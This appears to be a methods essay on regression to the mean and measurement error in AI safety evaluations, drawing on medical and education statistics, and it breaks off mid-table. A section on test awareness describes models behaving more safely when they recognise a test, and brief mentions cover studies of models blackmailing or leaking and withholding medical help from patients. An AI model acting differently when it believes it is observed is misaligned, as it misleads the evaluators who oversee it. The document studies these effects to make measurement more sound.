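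Selection can also happen within a single model. Suppose a developer tests a model on 20 categories of harm, tries to improve the two with the lowest scores and retests only those. If the categories' true scores and noise are spread like those in the running example, the two worst average about 32 at first and would average about 35 on a retest even if the developer changed nothing.

*Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that regression to the mean can easily be mistaken for a programme's effect when there is no equivalent comparison group. It suggests using data from a period without any intervention, or from a study's control group, to show how large the regression is. For AI models, this usually requires only evaluating the unmodified model again.

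### Why the weakest models seem to benefit most

Researchers often want to know whether an intervention helps unsafe models more than safe ones. An obvious method is to regress each model's change in score on its baseline score. If the intervention does nothing, the slope tends to

Cov(x₂ − x₁, x₁) / Var(x₁) = (100 − 125) / 125 = −0.2

which is λ − 1. A model that scored ten points lower at baseline appears to gain two points more, because the baseline's noise enters the change with a minus sign.

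The same problem affects correlations. Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, derive the correlation between change and baseline as

(r s₁ − s₀) / √(s₀² + s₁² − 2 r s₀ s₁)

where s₀ and s₁ are the standard deviations before and after, and r is the correlation between the two scores. (The result is positive only if r exceeds s₀/s₁, a ratio that Clifton and Clifton print upside down.) With an inert intervention in the running example, r is 0.8 and the formula gives −0.32. In a panel of 40 models, that correlation would be statistically significant about half the time. If the scores were all noise, it would be −0.71. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* accordingly points out that −0.71, and not zero, is the right null value when the two scores are uncorrelated.

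Medical researchers have drawn wrong conclusions from this pattern. Many trials of blood-pressure drugs reported that pressure fell most in patients who started with the highest pressure, and investigators concluded that the drugs were more potent in those patients. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* (Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues, 2013) reports that the association disappeared under apparently appropriate analyses.

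Using percentage changes does not solve the problem. With no intervention, the lowest tenth in the running example improves by 13% and the top tenth worsens by 6%. *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value* (Tu, 2016) shows that the usual test of percentage change against baseline is also misleading. Tu's alternative is to test whether the standard deviation has stayed the same fraction of the mean, but the false-positive rate of this test also rises with measurement error.

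A correction is possible if the reliability is known. With δ again as the change in the effect per point of true baseline, the slope of change on observed baseline tends to λδ − (1 − λ). Solving for δ gives Blomqvist's method, which Chiolero and colleagues write as

corrected slope = (observed slope + k) / (1 − k)

where k = 1 − λ is the noise's share of the variance. The next table applies it to the running example, where the correct k is 0.2.

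| True δ | Observed slope | Corrected with k = 0.1 | Corrected with k = 0.2 | Corrected with k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.28 | −0.20 | −0.10 | +0.03 |
| 0 | −0.20 | −0.11 | 0 | +0.14 |
| +0.25 | 0 | +0.11 | +0.25 | +0.43 |

In the last row, an intervention that helps safe models much more than unsafe ones appears to help them all equally. The results also depend heavily on k. A researcher who overestimates the noise by half gets the wrong sign in the first row.

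Chiolero and colleagues tested Blomqvist's method on simulated body mass index data for 500 children between the ages of five and ten. The true correlation between starting value and yearly change was 0.6. The method recovered this correlation on average, both when noise was about 5% of the variance and when it was half. The uncorrected correlation was too low in both cases, and was lower when there was more noise.

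When they have no estimate of the noise, some researchers use Oldham's method, which relates the change to the average of the two scores. If the intervention has no effect, the slope is zero, because the covariance of x₂ − x₁ with x₁ + x₂ is Var(x₂) − Var(x₁) and the two variances are equal. But the method assumes that the variance changes only if the effect depends on the baseline. Suppose a safety prompt's benefit varies between models with a standard deviation of 5, for reasons unrelated to their baseline. The variance of scores rises from 125 to 150, and Oldham's slope is about +0.1, which wrongly suggests that the prompt helps safer models more. Chiolero and colleagues also object that the method addresses a different question, because it relates the change to the value halfway between the two tests instead of to the baseline.

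Limits on the scale can produce a negative slope that isn't due to noise. A model that resists 95% of attacks can gain at most five points. A prompt that halves every model's rate of successful attacks adds 40 points for a model that resists 20% and 2.5 points for one that resists 95%. A study should therefore state whether it measures benefit in points or as a proportion of failures.

### A controlled experiment with fresh runs

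Researchers can test most AI models both with and without an intervention, which is rarely possible with patients. For an intervention such as a safety prompt, three runs per model are enough:

1. Run the evaluation without the prompt and use these scores to form the groups.
2. Run it again without the prompt, as the control.
3. Run it with the prompt.
4. Subtract each model's control score from its score with the prompt, and average the differences within each group.

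Suppose the prompt adds 6 points on average and helps unsafe models more, with δ = −0.2. The next table compares this design with a before-and-after test, which subtracts the first score from the score with the prompt.

| Group by first score | Mean first score | Mean true score | Before-and-after change | Controlled effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 30.4 | 34.3 | +13.1 | +9.1 |
| Lower half | 41.1 | 42.9 | +9.2 | +7.4 |
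| Upper half | 58.9 | 57.1 | +2.8 | +4.6 |
| Top tenth | 69.6 | 65.7 | −1.1 | +2.9 |
| All models | 50.0 | 50.0 | +6.0 | +6.0 |

The prompt appears to make the safest models worse in the before-and-after test, but it helps them by 2.9 points. The controlled effects are correct for the groups as formed, so 9.1 points is the right prediction for a company that plans to give the prompt to every model that scores in the lowest tenth on one run.

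The effect per point of baseline score is still attenuated. From the lowest tenth to the top tenth, the benefit falls by 6.3 points while the first score rises by 39.2, a slope of −0.16. The control run provides an independent second score, and dividing by the difference in control scores instead, 31.4 points, gives −0.2. Using the first score as an instrument extends this ratio to all the models, but with a panel of 40 the standard error is about 0.11, so a study of that size would detect a δ of −0.2 less than half the time.

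The most likely mistake is to save a run by using the first score both for grouping and as the control. The results are then those in the before-and-after column, even though the experiment looks controlled because every model has a treated and an untreated condition. A team that cannot do the extra run can use the split-half procedure, forming the groups on half the test items and measuring the effect on the other half.

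Chiolero and colleagues consider a related design for patients, in which a repeat baseline measurement replaces the first as the explanatory variable. They warn that two measurements taken close together may share noise, which would leave some regression to the mean.

### Training runs and random assignment

A training intervention is harder to test because each training run involves chance of its own, such as the order of the examples. Running the evaluation more often does not average out this variation. Suppose training luck shifts true scores with a standard deviation of 4 points and evaluation noise still has a standard deviation of 5. These are the standard errors of the difference between treated and untreated versions of one starting model:

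| Training runs per version | Evaluations per training run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.9 |

Ten training runs with one evaluation each give a far more precise estimate of the intervention's effect than one training run with ten evaluations, but they require much more compute.

If each model can receive only one version of the training, researchers can assign the models at random. Clifton and Clifton recommend analysing such trials with analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which fits

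score after = a + b × baseline score + c × group

where "group" is 1 for treated models and 0 for the others, and c is the estimated effect. Noise in the baseline does not bias c, since random assignment makes the baseline unrelated to the treatment. It does reduce how much the adjustment helps.

Their example of chance imbalance applies directly to models. Suppose an intervention with no effect is given to a group of models whose baseline scores are, by chance, 4 points lower than the control group's. On average, the treated models will score 3.2 points lower than the control group afterward, so comparing final scores makes the intervention look harmful. Comparing changes makes it look useful, because the treated models will have gained 0.8 points more. ANCOVA adjusts for the imbalance using the slope of 0.8 and gives an estimated effect of zero.

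With 20 treated and 20 untreated models in the running example, the standard error of the effect is about 3.5 points if researchers compare only final scores, 2.2 if they compare changes from baseline and 2.1 if they use ANCOVA. Testing all 40 models with and without the intervention reduces the standard error to 1.1 if there is no training luck, as when the intervention is a prompt. That design needs 80 runs, the same number as a randomised trial with a baseline run for each model.

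### Medical trials and the control group's risk

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they combine many trials to test whether a treatment works better where patients' baseline risk is higher. They cannot observe that risk, so they use the rate of events, such as heart attacks, in each trial's control group. That rate is a noisy measure of risk, and researchers also compare the treated group against it.

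*Measurement errors in control risk regression* (Guolo, 2021) describes the standard model, which regresses the treated group's risk on the control group's, usually on a logarithmic scale. A slope of 1 means the treatment has the same effect at every level of risk. Noise in the control rate pulls the estimated slope towards zero. If the reliability of the control rates is 0.8, a constant effect produces a slope of 0.8, and the treatment seems to help most where risk is highest. The bias is larger when trials are small or when their true control risks vary little between trials.

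A relation between risk and benefit isn't necessarily due to noise. *Cardiovascular event rate modifies response to pharmacologic LDL-C lowering in primary prevention* combines 17 trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs. For each reduction of 1 mmol/L in LDL cholesterol, the relative risk of an event fell by 36% in populations where the placebo group's yearly event rate was 1%, and by 13% where it was 3%. When a placebo group has unusually many events by chance, both the measured risk and the drug's apparent benefit rise, so this noise can't explain a benefit that shrinks as risk grows. The populations may still have differed in ways other than risk.

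Guolo compares several corrections. Structural methods assume a distribution for the true risks, such as the normal distribution, and estimate everything together. Score methods avoid that assumption and build the noise variance into the estimating equations. A third approach, SIMEX (simulation-extrapolation), adds extra noise to the data on purpose:

1. Estimate the slope from the original data.
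2. Add random noise with the same variance as the existing noise, estimate the slope again, and average over many repetitions.
3. Repeat with larger amounts of added noise.
4. Fit a curve to these slopes and extend it back to the point where there would be no noise.

With the running example's variances and a constant effect, the slope is 0.80 in the original data, 0.67 with one extra dose of noise, and 0.57 with two. A quadratic curve through these points gives a slope of 0.97 at zero noise, close to the true value of 1.

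In Guolo's simulations, structural methods were preferable when true risks varied a lot between trials, and score methods did better when the risks varied little and there were few trials. SIMEX was satisfactory in every scenario. An analyst of AI models could use the same methods by treating each model as a trial. All of these methods need the noise variance for each trial, which for an AI model follows from the number of prompts and repeated answers.

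### Groups formed from predicted outcomes

Researchers without a baseline run sometimes predict how each subject would have done without treatment, then compare the treatment's effects across groups with different predictions. For AI models, they might predict an untreated safety score from size, release date and scores on other benchmarks. A common version of this method fits the prediction to all the untreated subjects in the experiment, then uses those same subjects as the comparison group. *Endogenous Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Abadie, Chingos and West, 2018) shows that this can badly bias the estimated effects.

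The bias comes from overfitting. An untreated model with an unlucky outcome lowers the fitted prediction for models like it, so it is more likely to end up in the group with low predictions. Treated models aren't used in the fit, so their luck doesn't affect which group they end up in. The low group therefore contains too many unlucky untreated models, which makes the intervention look better than it is. The reverse happens in the high group.

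As a rough illustration, suppose researchers assign 40 models to an intervention that has no effect and 40 to a control condition, then predict scores from ten characteristics unrelated to safety. By chance, those characteristics will explain about a quarter of the variance among the control models. If the researchers split all 80 models into halves by predicted score, the intervention will appear to raise safety by about 4.5 points in the low half and reduce it by about 4.5 points in the high half. With 400 models in each condition, the bias falls to about 1.4 points. Unlike attenuation, this bias disappears as the number of models grows, provided the number of characteristics stays fixed.

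Abadie and colleagues study two alternatives to the usual method. The leave-one-out method predicts each untreated subject's outcome from a regression fitted to the other untreated subjects. The repeated split-sample method fits the prediction model on part of the untreated group, uses the remaining untreated subjects and the treated group to estimate the effects, and averages the results over many random splits. They apply both methods to the National JTPA Study, a US job-training experiment, and to Tennessee's STAR experiment on class sizes. They conclude that both perform well in realistic settings and correct the large bias of the usual method.

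Neither fix makes the predicted scores accurate. The estimated effects therefore apply to groups of models with low or high predicted scores, and a researcher who wants the effect per point of true baseline score still has to account for attenuation.

### Test awareness, an error that repetition leaves in place

Some errors cancel when researchers subtract a control score from a treated score. If a judge model consistently over-rates one model's style by 3 points, both scores include the 3 points. The error doesn't fully cancel if the intervention changes its size.

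Test awareness could cause this in safety evaluations. A model that recognises a test may behave more safely than it would in ordinary use, and an intervention may change how often it recognises one. Let s be the amount by which a model's average test score exceeds the average it would get in real use. The measured effect then tends to

effect in real use + (s with the intervention − s without it)

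Suppose a model scores 20 points higher in conversations it recognises as tests, and safety training raises the share it recognises from 20% to 50%. Its measured score rises by 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, even if its behaviour within recognised and unrecognised conversations stays the same. In that case, the training has not improved its behaviour in real use, where it does not treat conversations as tests.

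Averaging over runs reduces noise, but it does not remove these extra 6 points, which appear in every run with the intervention. An independent second score does not remove them either, because they are part of the true score on that test.

Evaluators can randomly vary how realistic the tests are, in the same way for the treated and untreated versions of the model. If the measured effect shrinks as the tests become harder to recognise, test awareness probably accounts for part of it. This approach is better than looking only at conversations that the model did not recognise as tests, because the intervention affects which conversations those are. If the trained model recognises all but the subtlest tests, the remaining conversations differ from those left over before training.

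### Reporting scores before and after mitigation

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should test models both with and without their safeguards. Testing the "pre-mitigation" model, which refuses no requests, shows what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards. If training does not produce such a model along the way, the developer has to make one for the evaluation. The "post-mitigation" model includes safeguards such as refusal training and filters, and testing it shows how well they work.

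Their review found that, as of early 2025, companies rarely reported results for models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI compared the two versions in detail in its o1 system card. Google tested Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities only with its safeguards, while Anthropic reported results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but not for the finished models. DeepSeek-V3's model card had no safety evaluation.

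Two scores are enough to show a change, but a reader also needs to know whether the company chose the model or the test because of its first score. To rule out regression to the mean, a report should contain:

1. The rule for choosing which models and test categories to mitigate or report, with results for the ones not chosen.
2. A fresh run of the unmitigated version, made after that choice, with the same prompts, settings and judge as the run of the mitigated version.
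3. The number of questions, answers per question and training runs for each version, with standard errors.

A reader can make a rough check even if a report gives only one score before and one after. Suppose a company picks out a model that scored 30, applies a mitigation and reports a new score of 38. If comparable models average 50 and the reliability is 0.8, the expected score on an unchanged retest is 34, so regression to the mean accounts for half the improvement. Retest scores also vary around 34 with a standard deviation of 6.7, so an unchanged model could easily score 38 by chance. The average has to come from comparable models because a model from an unusually safe family regresses towards that family's average rather than the average of all models.

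Readers cannot make this check if a report states only whether a model crossed a threshold. Bowen and colleagues accept such reports as a minimum for public disclosure, with fuller results going to government bodies where security prevents publication. If the pass mark in the running example is 40, a model that fails with a score of 38 has an expected retest score of 40.4, so it would pass the second time slightly more often than not, even without any mitigation.

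## Non-randomised comparisons: treated and untreated models matched on a noisy score

Researchers outside an AI company rarely decide which models receive a safety intervention. They can compare models whose developers adopted it with those whose developers did not, but the adopters' models may have been safer to begin with. Researchers usually adjust for this by comparing treated and untreated models with the same baseline score. They sort models into score bands, pair each treated model with a similar untreated one, or include the score in a regression. If the score is noisy, part of the initial difference between the groups remains in the estimated effect.

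### The difference that matching leaves behind

Suppose the treated models have a mean true score of 55 and the untreated ones 45. Within each group, true scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, so the reliability is 0.8. Each point of true score lowers the harm outcome by 0.5, as in the running example, and the intervention does nothing. Without adjustment, the treated models' mean harm outcome is 5 points lower, entirely because their true scores are higher.

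Now take one treated and one untreated model that both scored 60. The treated model is 5 points above its group's mean, so its expected true score is 55 + 0.8 × 5 = 59. The untreated model is 15 points above its group's mean, and its expected true score is 45 + 0.8 × 15 = 57. More of the untreated model's score is luck. The same gap of 2 points appears at every observed score, because

gap in true scores at equal observed scores = (1 − λ)(μ_T − μ_U) = 0.2 × 10 = 2

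where μ_T and μ_U are the mean true scores of the treated and untreated groups. Multiplying by −0.5 gives −1.0, so an inert intervention appears to reduce harm by 1.0. If the intervention has a real effect τ, the estimate tends to τ − 1.0.

The λ in this formula is the reliability within each group. Reliability across the whole panel is higher, at 0.83 with equal numbers in the two groups, because the gap between the groups adds to the spread of true scores. Using that figure would give a leftover bias of 0.83 instead of 1.0.

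Matching more closely on the observed score does not reduce the bias, and matching loosely increases it. Within a ten-point band, treated models still tend to have higher observed scores than untreated ones, and the inert intervention appears to reduce harm by about 1.3. If the researcher matches models only by whether they fall in the upper or lower half of the panel, the apparent reduction is about 2.5.

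Adding models makes the false result more likely to be statistically significant. If u, the other influences on harm, has a standard deviation of 5, a regression that adjusts for the observed score finds a significant effect of the inert intervention in about 8% of panels with 40 models, 38% with 400 and 96% with 2,000. Dong and Millimet prove that ordinary regression is still consistent if the number of noisy scores grows more slowly than the sample. Its usual significance tests are valid in large samples only if that number grows more slowly than the square root of the sample size. A panel in which developers used a short version of the test for only a few models might come close to meeting that condition. In most panels, every score is noisy, so the number of noisy scores grows as fast as the sample.

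If λ is known, the researcher can correct the estimate with the slope of outcome on score within the groups, which is −0.4 here:

corrected effect = gap in mean outcomes − (slope / λ) × gap in mean scores

This gives −5 − (−0.4/0.8) × 10 = 0. The corrected effect is sensitive to λ. It is −0.6 if λ is 0.9 and +0.7 if λ is 0.7. The score from a second run can be used as an instrument for the first score, in a regression that also includes treatment status, instead of assuming a value for λ.

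### The Head Start dispute

The bias reverses when the treated group is the weaker one. If the treated models in the example had true scores 10 points lower than the untreated ones, the inert intervention would appear to add 1.0 to the harm outcome, and one that reduced harm by 0.8 would seem to increase it by 0.2. A dispute about this kind of error followed the first large evaluation of Head Start, a US preschool programme for children from poor families.

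Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, recount a dispute over Head Start. The first analyses adjusted for families' socioeconomic status and found that children who had attended a shorter, summer-only version of the programme did worse on an educational test than children who had not attended. This suggested that the programme could be harmful. In 1970, Donald Campbell and Albert Erlebacher objected that socioeconomic status was measured with error, so adjusting for it could not completely remove the differences between the two groups.

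Their argument covered compensatory education in general. *Conditions for the Presence or Absence of a Bias in Treatment Effect* (Barnow, 1972) quotes a passage in which they point out that such programmes go to the neediest children, while evaluators look for a comparison group among untreated children in the same community, who are often more able. Matching, analysis of covariance and partial correlation then all make the programme look harmful, whether or not the children took a test beforehand.

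Barnow wrote out the model behind Campbell and Erlebacher's simulation. Treated children come from a population with a mean true ability of 4 and untreated children from one with a mean of 6. In each population, true ability and the noise in each test both have a variance of 1, so the reliability is 0.5. The leftover bias is therefore 0.5 × (4 − 6) = −1.0. In Barnow's own simulation with 2,000 children, a programme with no effect appeared to lower scores by 0.9955 points. A programme that raised every child's score by half a point would have appeared to lower scores by about half a point.

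Comparing each child's change in score would have avoided the bias in this model, since the noise averages out within each group and nobody's ability changes between the tests. Campbell and Erlebacher acknowledged this but called change scores "such a treacherous quicksand" that they were reluctant to recommend them. Barnow adds that the method fails in more complicated models, such as those in which ability grows. For AI models, this comparison is often impossible because the baseline score and the harm outcome are on different scales.

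Later reanalyses by Jay Magidson, and by Peter Bentler and J. Arthur Woodward, allowed for measurement error. According to Brunner and Austin, these reanalyses ruled out harmful effects entirely, and the remaining disagreement was about whether the data showed a benefit for white children in the summer-only programme. Bentler and Woodward wrote in their title that positive effects "are not yet demonstrable".

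### How often a variable with no effect looks significant

Brunner and Austin measured how often this kind of error produces a false positive. They simulated an outcome that depends on the true value of one variable but not on a second, correlated variable. They added noise to both variables, ran an ordinary regression and tested whether the second variable had an effect. A valid test at the usual 5% level would wrongly find an effect in 5% of data sets.

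They used five sample sizes from 50 to 1,000, five reliabilities from 0.50 to 0.95 for each variable, and various correlations, effect strengths and distributions. They generated 10,000 data sets for each of the 7,500 combinations. The next table gives the false-positive rates when both reliabilities are 0.90, all variables are normal and the first variable explains half of the variance in the outcome.

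| Sample size | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.75 | Correlation 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| 100 | 5% | 6% | 15% | 28% |
| 250 | 5% | 6% | 31% | 59% |
| 500 | 5% | 8% | 53% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 12% | 83% | 99% |

(The column headings printed in the article differ from the correlations in its text. The article's formula for the bias agrees with the text, so the table uses those values.)

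The correlations are between the true variables. In the matching example, the correlation between treatment and true score is 0.45, which falls between the second and third columns. Averaged over all 7,500 combinations, the false-positive rate was about 38%. The rate was higher when the controlled variable was less reliable and lower when the tested variable was less reliable. In the matching example, the tested variable is treatment status, which researchers usually know exactly, so noise in it will seldom lower the false-positive rate.

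Noise in the controlled variable can also reverse the sign of an estimated effect. In another simulation, which had 500 observations and a controlled variable with a reliability of 0.50, the second variable had a real negative effect. When that effect was weak enough, the regression often gave a significant positive estimate.

Converting the controlled score to groups or ranks adds further error. Brunner and Austin cite published results showing that median splits inflate the false-positive rate in both linear and logistic regression. In unpublished work, they found that two groups are worse than three and three are worse than four. When they controlled for the ranks of a score with no noise, the test still rejected a true null hypothesis in 544 of 1,000 data sets. The true variables in that simulation had a correlation of 0.90, much higher than most comparisons of AI models would have.

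Converting scores to ranks or groups discards some of the differences between them, which acts much like adding noise. For a noise-free, normally distributed score, the squared correlation with the original score is 0.95 for ranks, 0.79 for equal thirds and 0.64 for a median split. A researcher who has the full score should therefore adjust for it rather than for its rank or group.

Balancing the groups doesn't solve the problem either. Brunner and Austin simulated two correlated yes-or-no variables and misrecorded the control variable for 40% of units. The test gave a false positive in 995 of 1,000 data sets. They then discarded data until all four combinations of the recorded variables had 50 observations each, but this didn't balance the true values, and the test still gave 919 false positives.

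They advise measuring each explanatory variable twice, preferably on different occasions and with different methods, and using a statistical model that includes the measurement error.

### Which score decided who was treated

All the examples so far assume that noise in the researcher's score did not affect which units were treated. Goldberger, in *Selection Bias in Evaluating Treatment Effects*, and Barnow showed that the bias can disappear when the noise did affect selection. Goldberger considers a programme that has no effect and is given to the weaker half of a normally distributed population. Adjusting for the pretest makes the programme look harmful if the weaker half is chosen by true ability, but leaves no bias if it is chosen by pretest score.

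The treated children are less able whether selection is on true ability or on the pretest. But when the pretest decides who is treated, children with equal scores receive the same treatment, so treatment status adds no information about ability beyond the score. In Barnow's simulations with 2,000 children, the inert programme's estimated effect was −1.28 points when selection was on true ability and 0.02 points when it was on the pretest.

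A third case can arise with AI models: a developer may choose which models to treat using its own internal evaluation, while an outside researcher adjusts for a score from a separate run. The next table applies all three cases to the running example, assuming the developer gives a safeguard that has no effect to the weaker half of its models. A positive number means the safeguard appears to increase harm.

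| Score used to choose the treated half | Gap in outcomes | Adjusted for the researcher's score | Adjusted with the noise-corrected slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score | +8.0 | +3.3 | 0 |
| A separate run, equally noisy | +7.1 | +2.4 | 0 |
| The researcher's score | +7.1 | 0 | −1.8 |

The last column uses the true slope of −0.5 instead of the attenuated one. This correction gives the right answer in the first two rows but creates a bias in the third, where none was needed. Using a second run as an instrument gives an even more biased estimate in the third row, −4.9, because the noise in the first score is related to treatment there. Adding the second run to the regression as another control, however, makes the third-row estimate more precise without biasing it.

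A researcher therefore has to find out how the developer chose which models to treat. If the developer followed a written rule based on one published score, adjusting for that score is enough, provided the regression has the right shape. If it relied on red-team reports, staff judgement or several unpublished tests, the decision probably followed the true score more closely than any one run does. When the rule is unknown, the researcher can report both adjusted estimates. In a large panel from this example, the real effect lies between them if the developer selected models on something between the true score and the researcher's observed score.

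Selecting models for treatment by their observed score makes the estimated effect less precise, because treatment and score are closely related. Barnow reports Goldberger's finding that this design is about 9/25 as efficient as a randomised experiment of the same size. It would need about 2.8 times as many models to be equally precise.

### Schools chosen by noisy test scores

Even when adjusting for the observed score removes the bias, it may not give the most accurate estimate, because part of the adjustment is for luck on the first test, which is unrelated to later outcomes. *Propensity score adjustment when errors in achievement measures inform treatment assignment* (Wasserman, Hansen and Elliott, 2026) studies this trade-off for schools.

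US states must identify schools where particular groups of students, such as those from low-income families, consistently underperform. Texas funds extra school days to reduce summer learning loss, and school districts may require them at such schools. The decision depends on students' observed scores, and the average for a group of only a few students can be far from what they would average if they took the test many times.

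To compare schools with and without extra days, Wasserman and colleagues use propensity scores. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a school with given characteristics takes part in the programme. Researchers match participating schools to others with similar probabilities. The ordinary method estimates the probability from the observed test scores, and the paper introduces two alternatives:

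- **Regression calibration** replaces each observed average with a prediction of the true average. The prediction moves a small group's score further towards what is typical for similar schools.
- **The maximum-likelihood method** first models how observed scores affect participation. It then averages over the noise to get the probability of participation for a school with a given true score.

Both need an outside estimate of the noise. State education agencies publish one for individual students' scores, and dividing that noise variance by the number of students gives the noise variance of a group average.

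The simulations have 500 schools, and about a third of them join a programme because of their observed scores. The programme raises these schools' scores by 5.5 points on average. The next table shows the results of matching.

| Student groups | Uncorrected: bias | Uncorrected: typical error | Calibration: bias | Calibration: typical error | Maximum likelihood: bias | Maximum likelihood: typical error |
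|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All large | −0.6 | 17.6 | −1.3 | 17.1 | −1.4 | 16.0 |
| Moderate | −0.7 | 26.5 | −4.4 | 19.7 | +8.2 | 17.0 |
| Small | +0.4 | 50.7 | −0.9 | 34.2 | −12.9 | 35.3 |

Uncorrected matching has the least bias in every row, as Goldberger's result would suggest for selection on observed scores. The corrections have smaller typical errors because their estimates vary less. They also leave fewer schools unmatched. In simulations with moderate and small groups and the loosest matching rule, uncorrected matching left 21% of participating schools unmatched, compared with 5% for regression calibration and 2% for maximum likelihood.

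These results don't fit the abstract's claim that the new methods reduce bias more in matching. The methods did reduce bias when the researchers weighted schools instead of matching them. For small groups, the maximum-likelihood method's bias of −12.9 is more than twice the size of the programme's effect and would make a helpful programme look harmful. Regression calibration seems safer for these groups, but its typical error is still about six times the effect.

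Wasserman and colleagues then matched 125 Texas schools that had added days and checked the result with a placebo test, which looks for differences in an outcome the programme could not have affected. They used the 2019 test scores of white and Asian third-graders, which predated the programme and were left out of the matching. White students' scores did not differ significantly, but Asian students' scores differed by more than 40 points under all three methods, so none of the methods had made the schools fully comparable. Researchers comparing AI models could run the same check using pre-intervention scores from evaluations they left out of the matching.

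### When a limit on the score triggers a safeguard

Suppose a developer switches on an output filter for every model that scores below 40 on a safety evaluation. The observed score alone determines treatment, so a researcher can use a regression-discontinuity comparison. The researcher fits one line to the outcomes of models just below 40 and another to those just above, and takes the gap between the lines at 40 as the filter's effect. This works if, without the filter, expected outcomes would have changed smoothly with the observed score.

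Simply comparing average outcomes on the two sides of the limit is not a randomised experiment, though researchers often justify this design by saying that luck decides which side a unit falls on. In the running example, models up to 2 points below the limit score about 2 points lower on average than those up to 2 points above it. Since expected harm changes by 0.4 for each point of observed score, a filter with no effect would appear to add 0.8 to the harm outcome.

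Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, use the noise itself as the source of random assignment. Their method rests on three assumptions:

1. Treatment depends only on whether the observed score crosses the limit.
2. The observed score averages to the true score, and the distribution of the noise is known.
3. Among units with the same true score, the noise is unrelated to the outcomes they would have with or without treatment.

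With a noise standard deviation of 5, a model with a true score of 42 has a 34% chance of scoring below 40 and getting the filter. For a true score of 36 the chance is 79%, and for 50 it is 2%. Treatment is therefore random among models with the same true score, but the researcher cannot see which models those are.

The method gets around this by weighting the observed scores on each side of the limit. Let h₊(θ) be the average weight that a model with true score θ contributes to the treated side over repeated runs, and h₋(θ) the average weight it contributes to the untreated side. If the two are equal at every true score, the weighted groups have the same mix of true scores and the comparison is unbiased. If they are not, and the treatment has the same effect on every unit, then

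size of the bias ≤ M × largest difference between h₊(θ) and h₋(θ)

where M is the furthest that the expected untreated outcome can be from some central value. Weights that make the difference smaller usually make the estimate more variable, so the researcher has to balance the two.

Eckles and colleagues apply this to 11,306 patients diagnosed with HIV in South Africa, asking whether immediate treatment kept patients in medical care a year later. Guidelines at the time called for immediate treatment if a patient's count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, was below 350 per microlitre of blood. Repeated measurements of 553 other people gave a noise standard deviation of 0.19 on the logarithmic scale, enough to make treatment close to random for patients near the limit.

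The usual regression-discontinuity method estimated that treatment raised the share of patients still in care by 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 25). The noise-based method estimated 11 points (1 to 21). Its interval is wider, but it relies on a noise model instead of an assumption about how sharply the outcome curve can bend near the limit. Assuming too little noise makes the estimate less precise but leaves it valid, so Eckles and colleagues suggest using a conservative lower bound on the noise from repeated measurements.

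Researchers can measure noise unusually well in AI evaluations, because they can repeat the evaluations and calculate the variance with Miller's formulas. When the noise is normal and the sample is large enough, the right weights can bring the limit on bias as close to zero as the researcher wants. But a pass rate from a fixed number of prompts has binomial noise, and Eckles and colleagues show that the method then gives only a range for the effect, even with unlimited data. With 100 prompts there are only 101 possible scores, and no weighting of the scores above the cutoff can exactly reproduce the mix of true scores below it.

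Small panels are a bigger problem. In a panel of 40 models like the running example's, about ten would score within 5 points of the limit. Fitting the two lines to those ten gives an effect with a standard error of about 7, as large as the standard deviation of the harm outcome. With 400 models, the standard error would be about 2.2. Adjusting for the score across the whole panel reduces it to about 3 with 40 models and 1 with 400, but this works only if the relation between score and harm remains a straight line far from the limit.

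Repeated testing lets a researcher use more of the panel. If the unfiltered models are still available, the researcher can run the evaluation many times on each one to get close to its true score, then compare models with nearly equal averages, some of which got the filter because their official run happened to fall below 40. About 16 of the 40 models would have at least a 5% chance of scoring on each side of that cutoff, so all 16 can contribute. This method directly uses the random assignment that Eckles and colleagues have to recover through weights.

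Several practices would undermine the comparison. If the developer reruns models that fail and counts the better score, the researcher has to adjust for that better score, because the first run alone no longer determines treatment. If engineers modify a model that narrowly fails until it passes, the models just above the limit will have had extra work that the models below it have not. Using the same judge for the evaluation and the harm outcome breaks the third assumption. And if a score below 40 also triggers closer monitoring, the estimate captures the combined effect of the filter and the monitoring.

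Even a sound comparison at the limit measures the filter's effect only on models that score near 40. A developer thinking of raising the limit to 45 needs to know the effect on models that score between 40 and 45. Eckles and colleagues show how to choose weights to estimate that effect, and to estimate what would change if a more accurate test decided which units were treated. For the filter, this test could be the same evaluation with 1,000 prompts instead of 100.

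## Observational studies of AI models ranked by safety or capability scores

Many comparisons of AI models involve neither a cutoff nor an intervention. Researchers score a panel of models on two tests and check whether the models that rank high on one also rank high on the other. Five studies from 2026 show how noise, small panels and related models limit the use of such correlations as evidence about interventions, such as whether making models more capable will also make them safer.

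Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents. They also measured each model's knowledge by its average standardised score on the multiple-choice test MMLU and the science test GPQA, and compared this with how often the model avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 open models by reinforcement learning and related the harm the models learned to do to the models' published benchmark scores.

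In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) ranked models by how intensively their developers had trained them for safety, then measured how much more medical help the models withheld from patients than from doctors. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and inside scaffolds, which are programs that build a model into a longer procedure. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compares the rankings of 53 models across 56 benchmarks.

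| Study | Models | What orders the models | Outcome | Evidence on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 21, later 40 | Knowledge score | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Split-half reliability of most tests |
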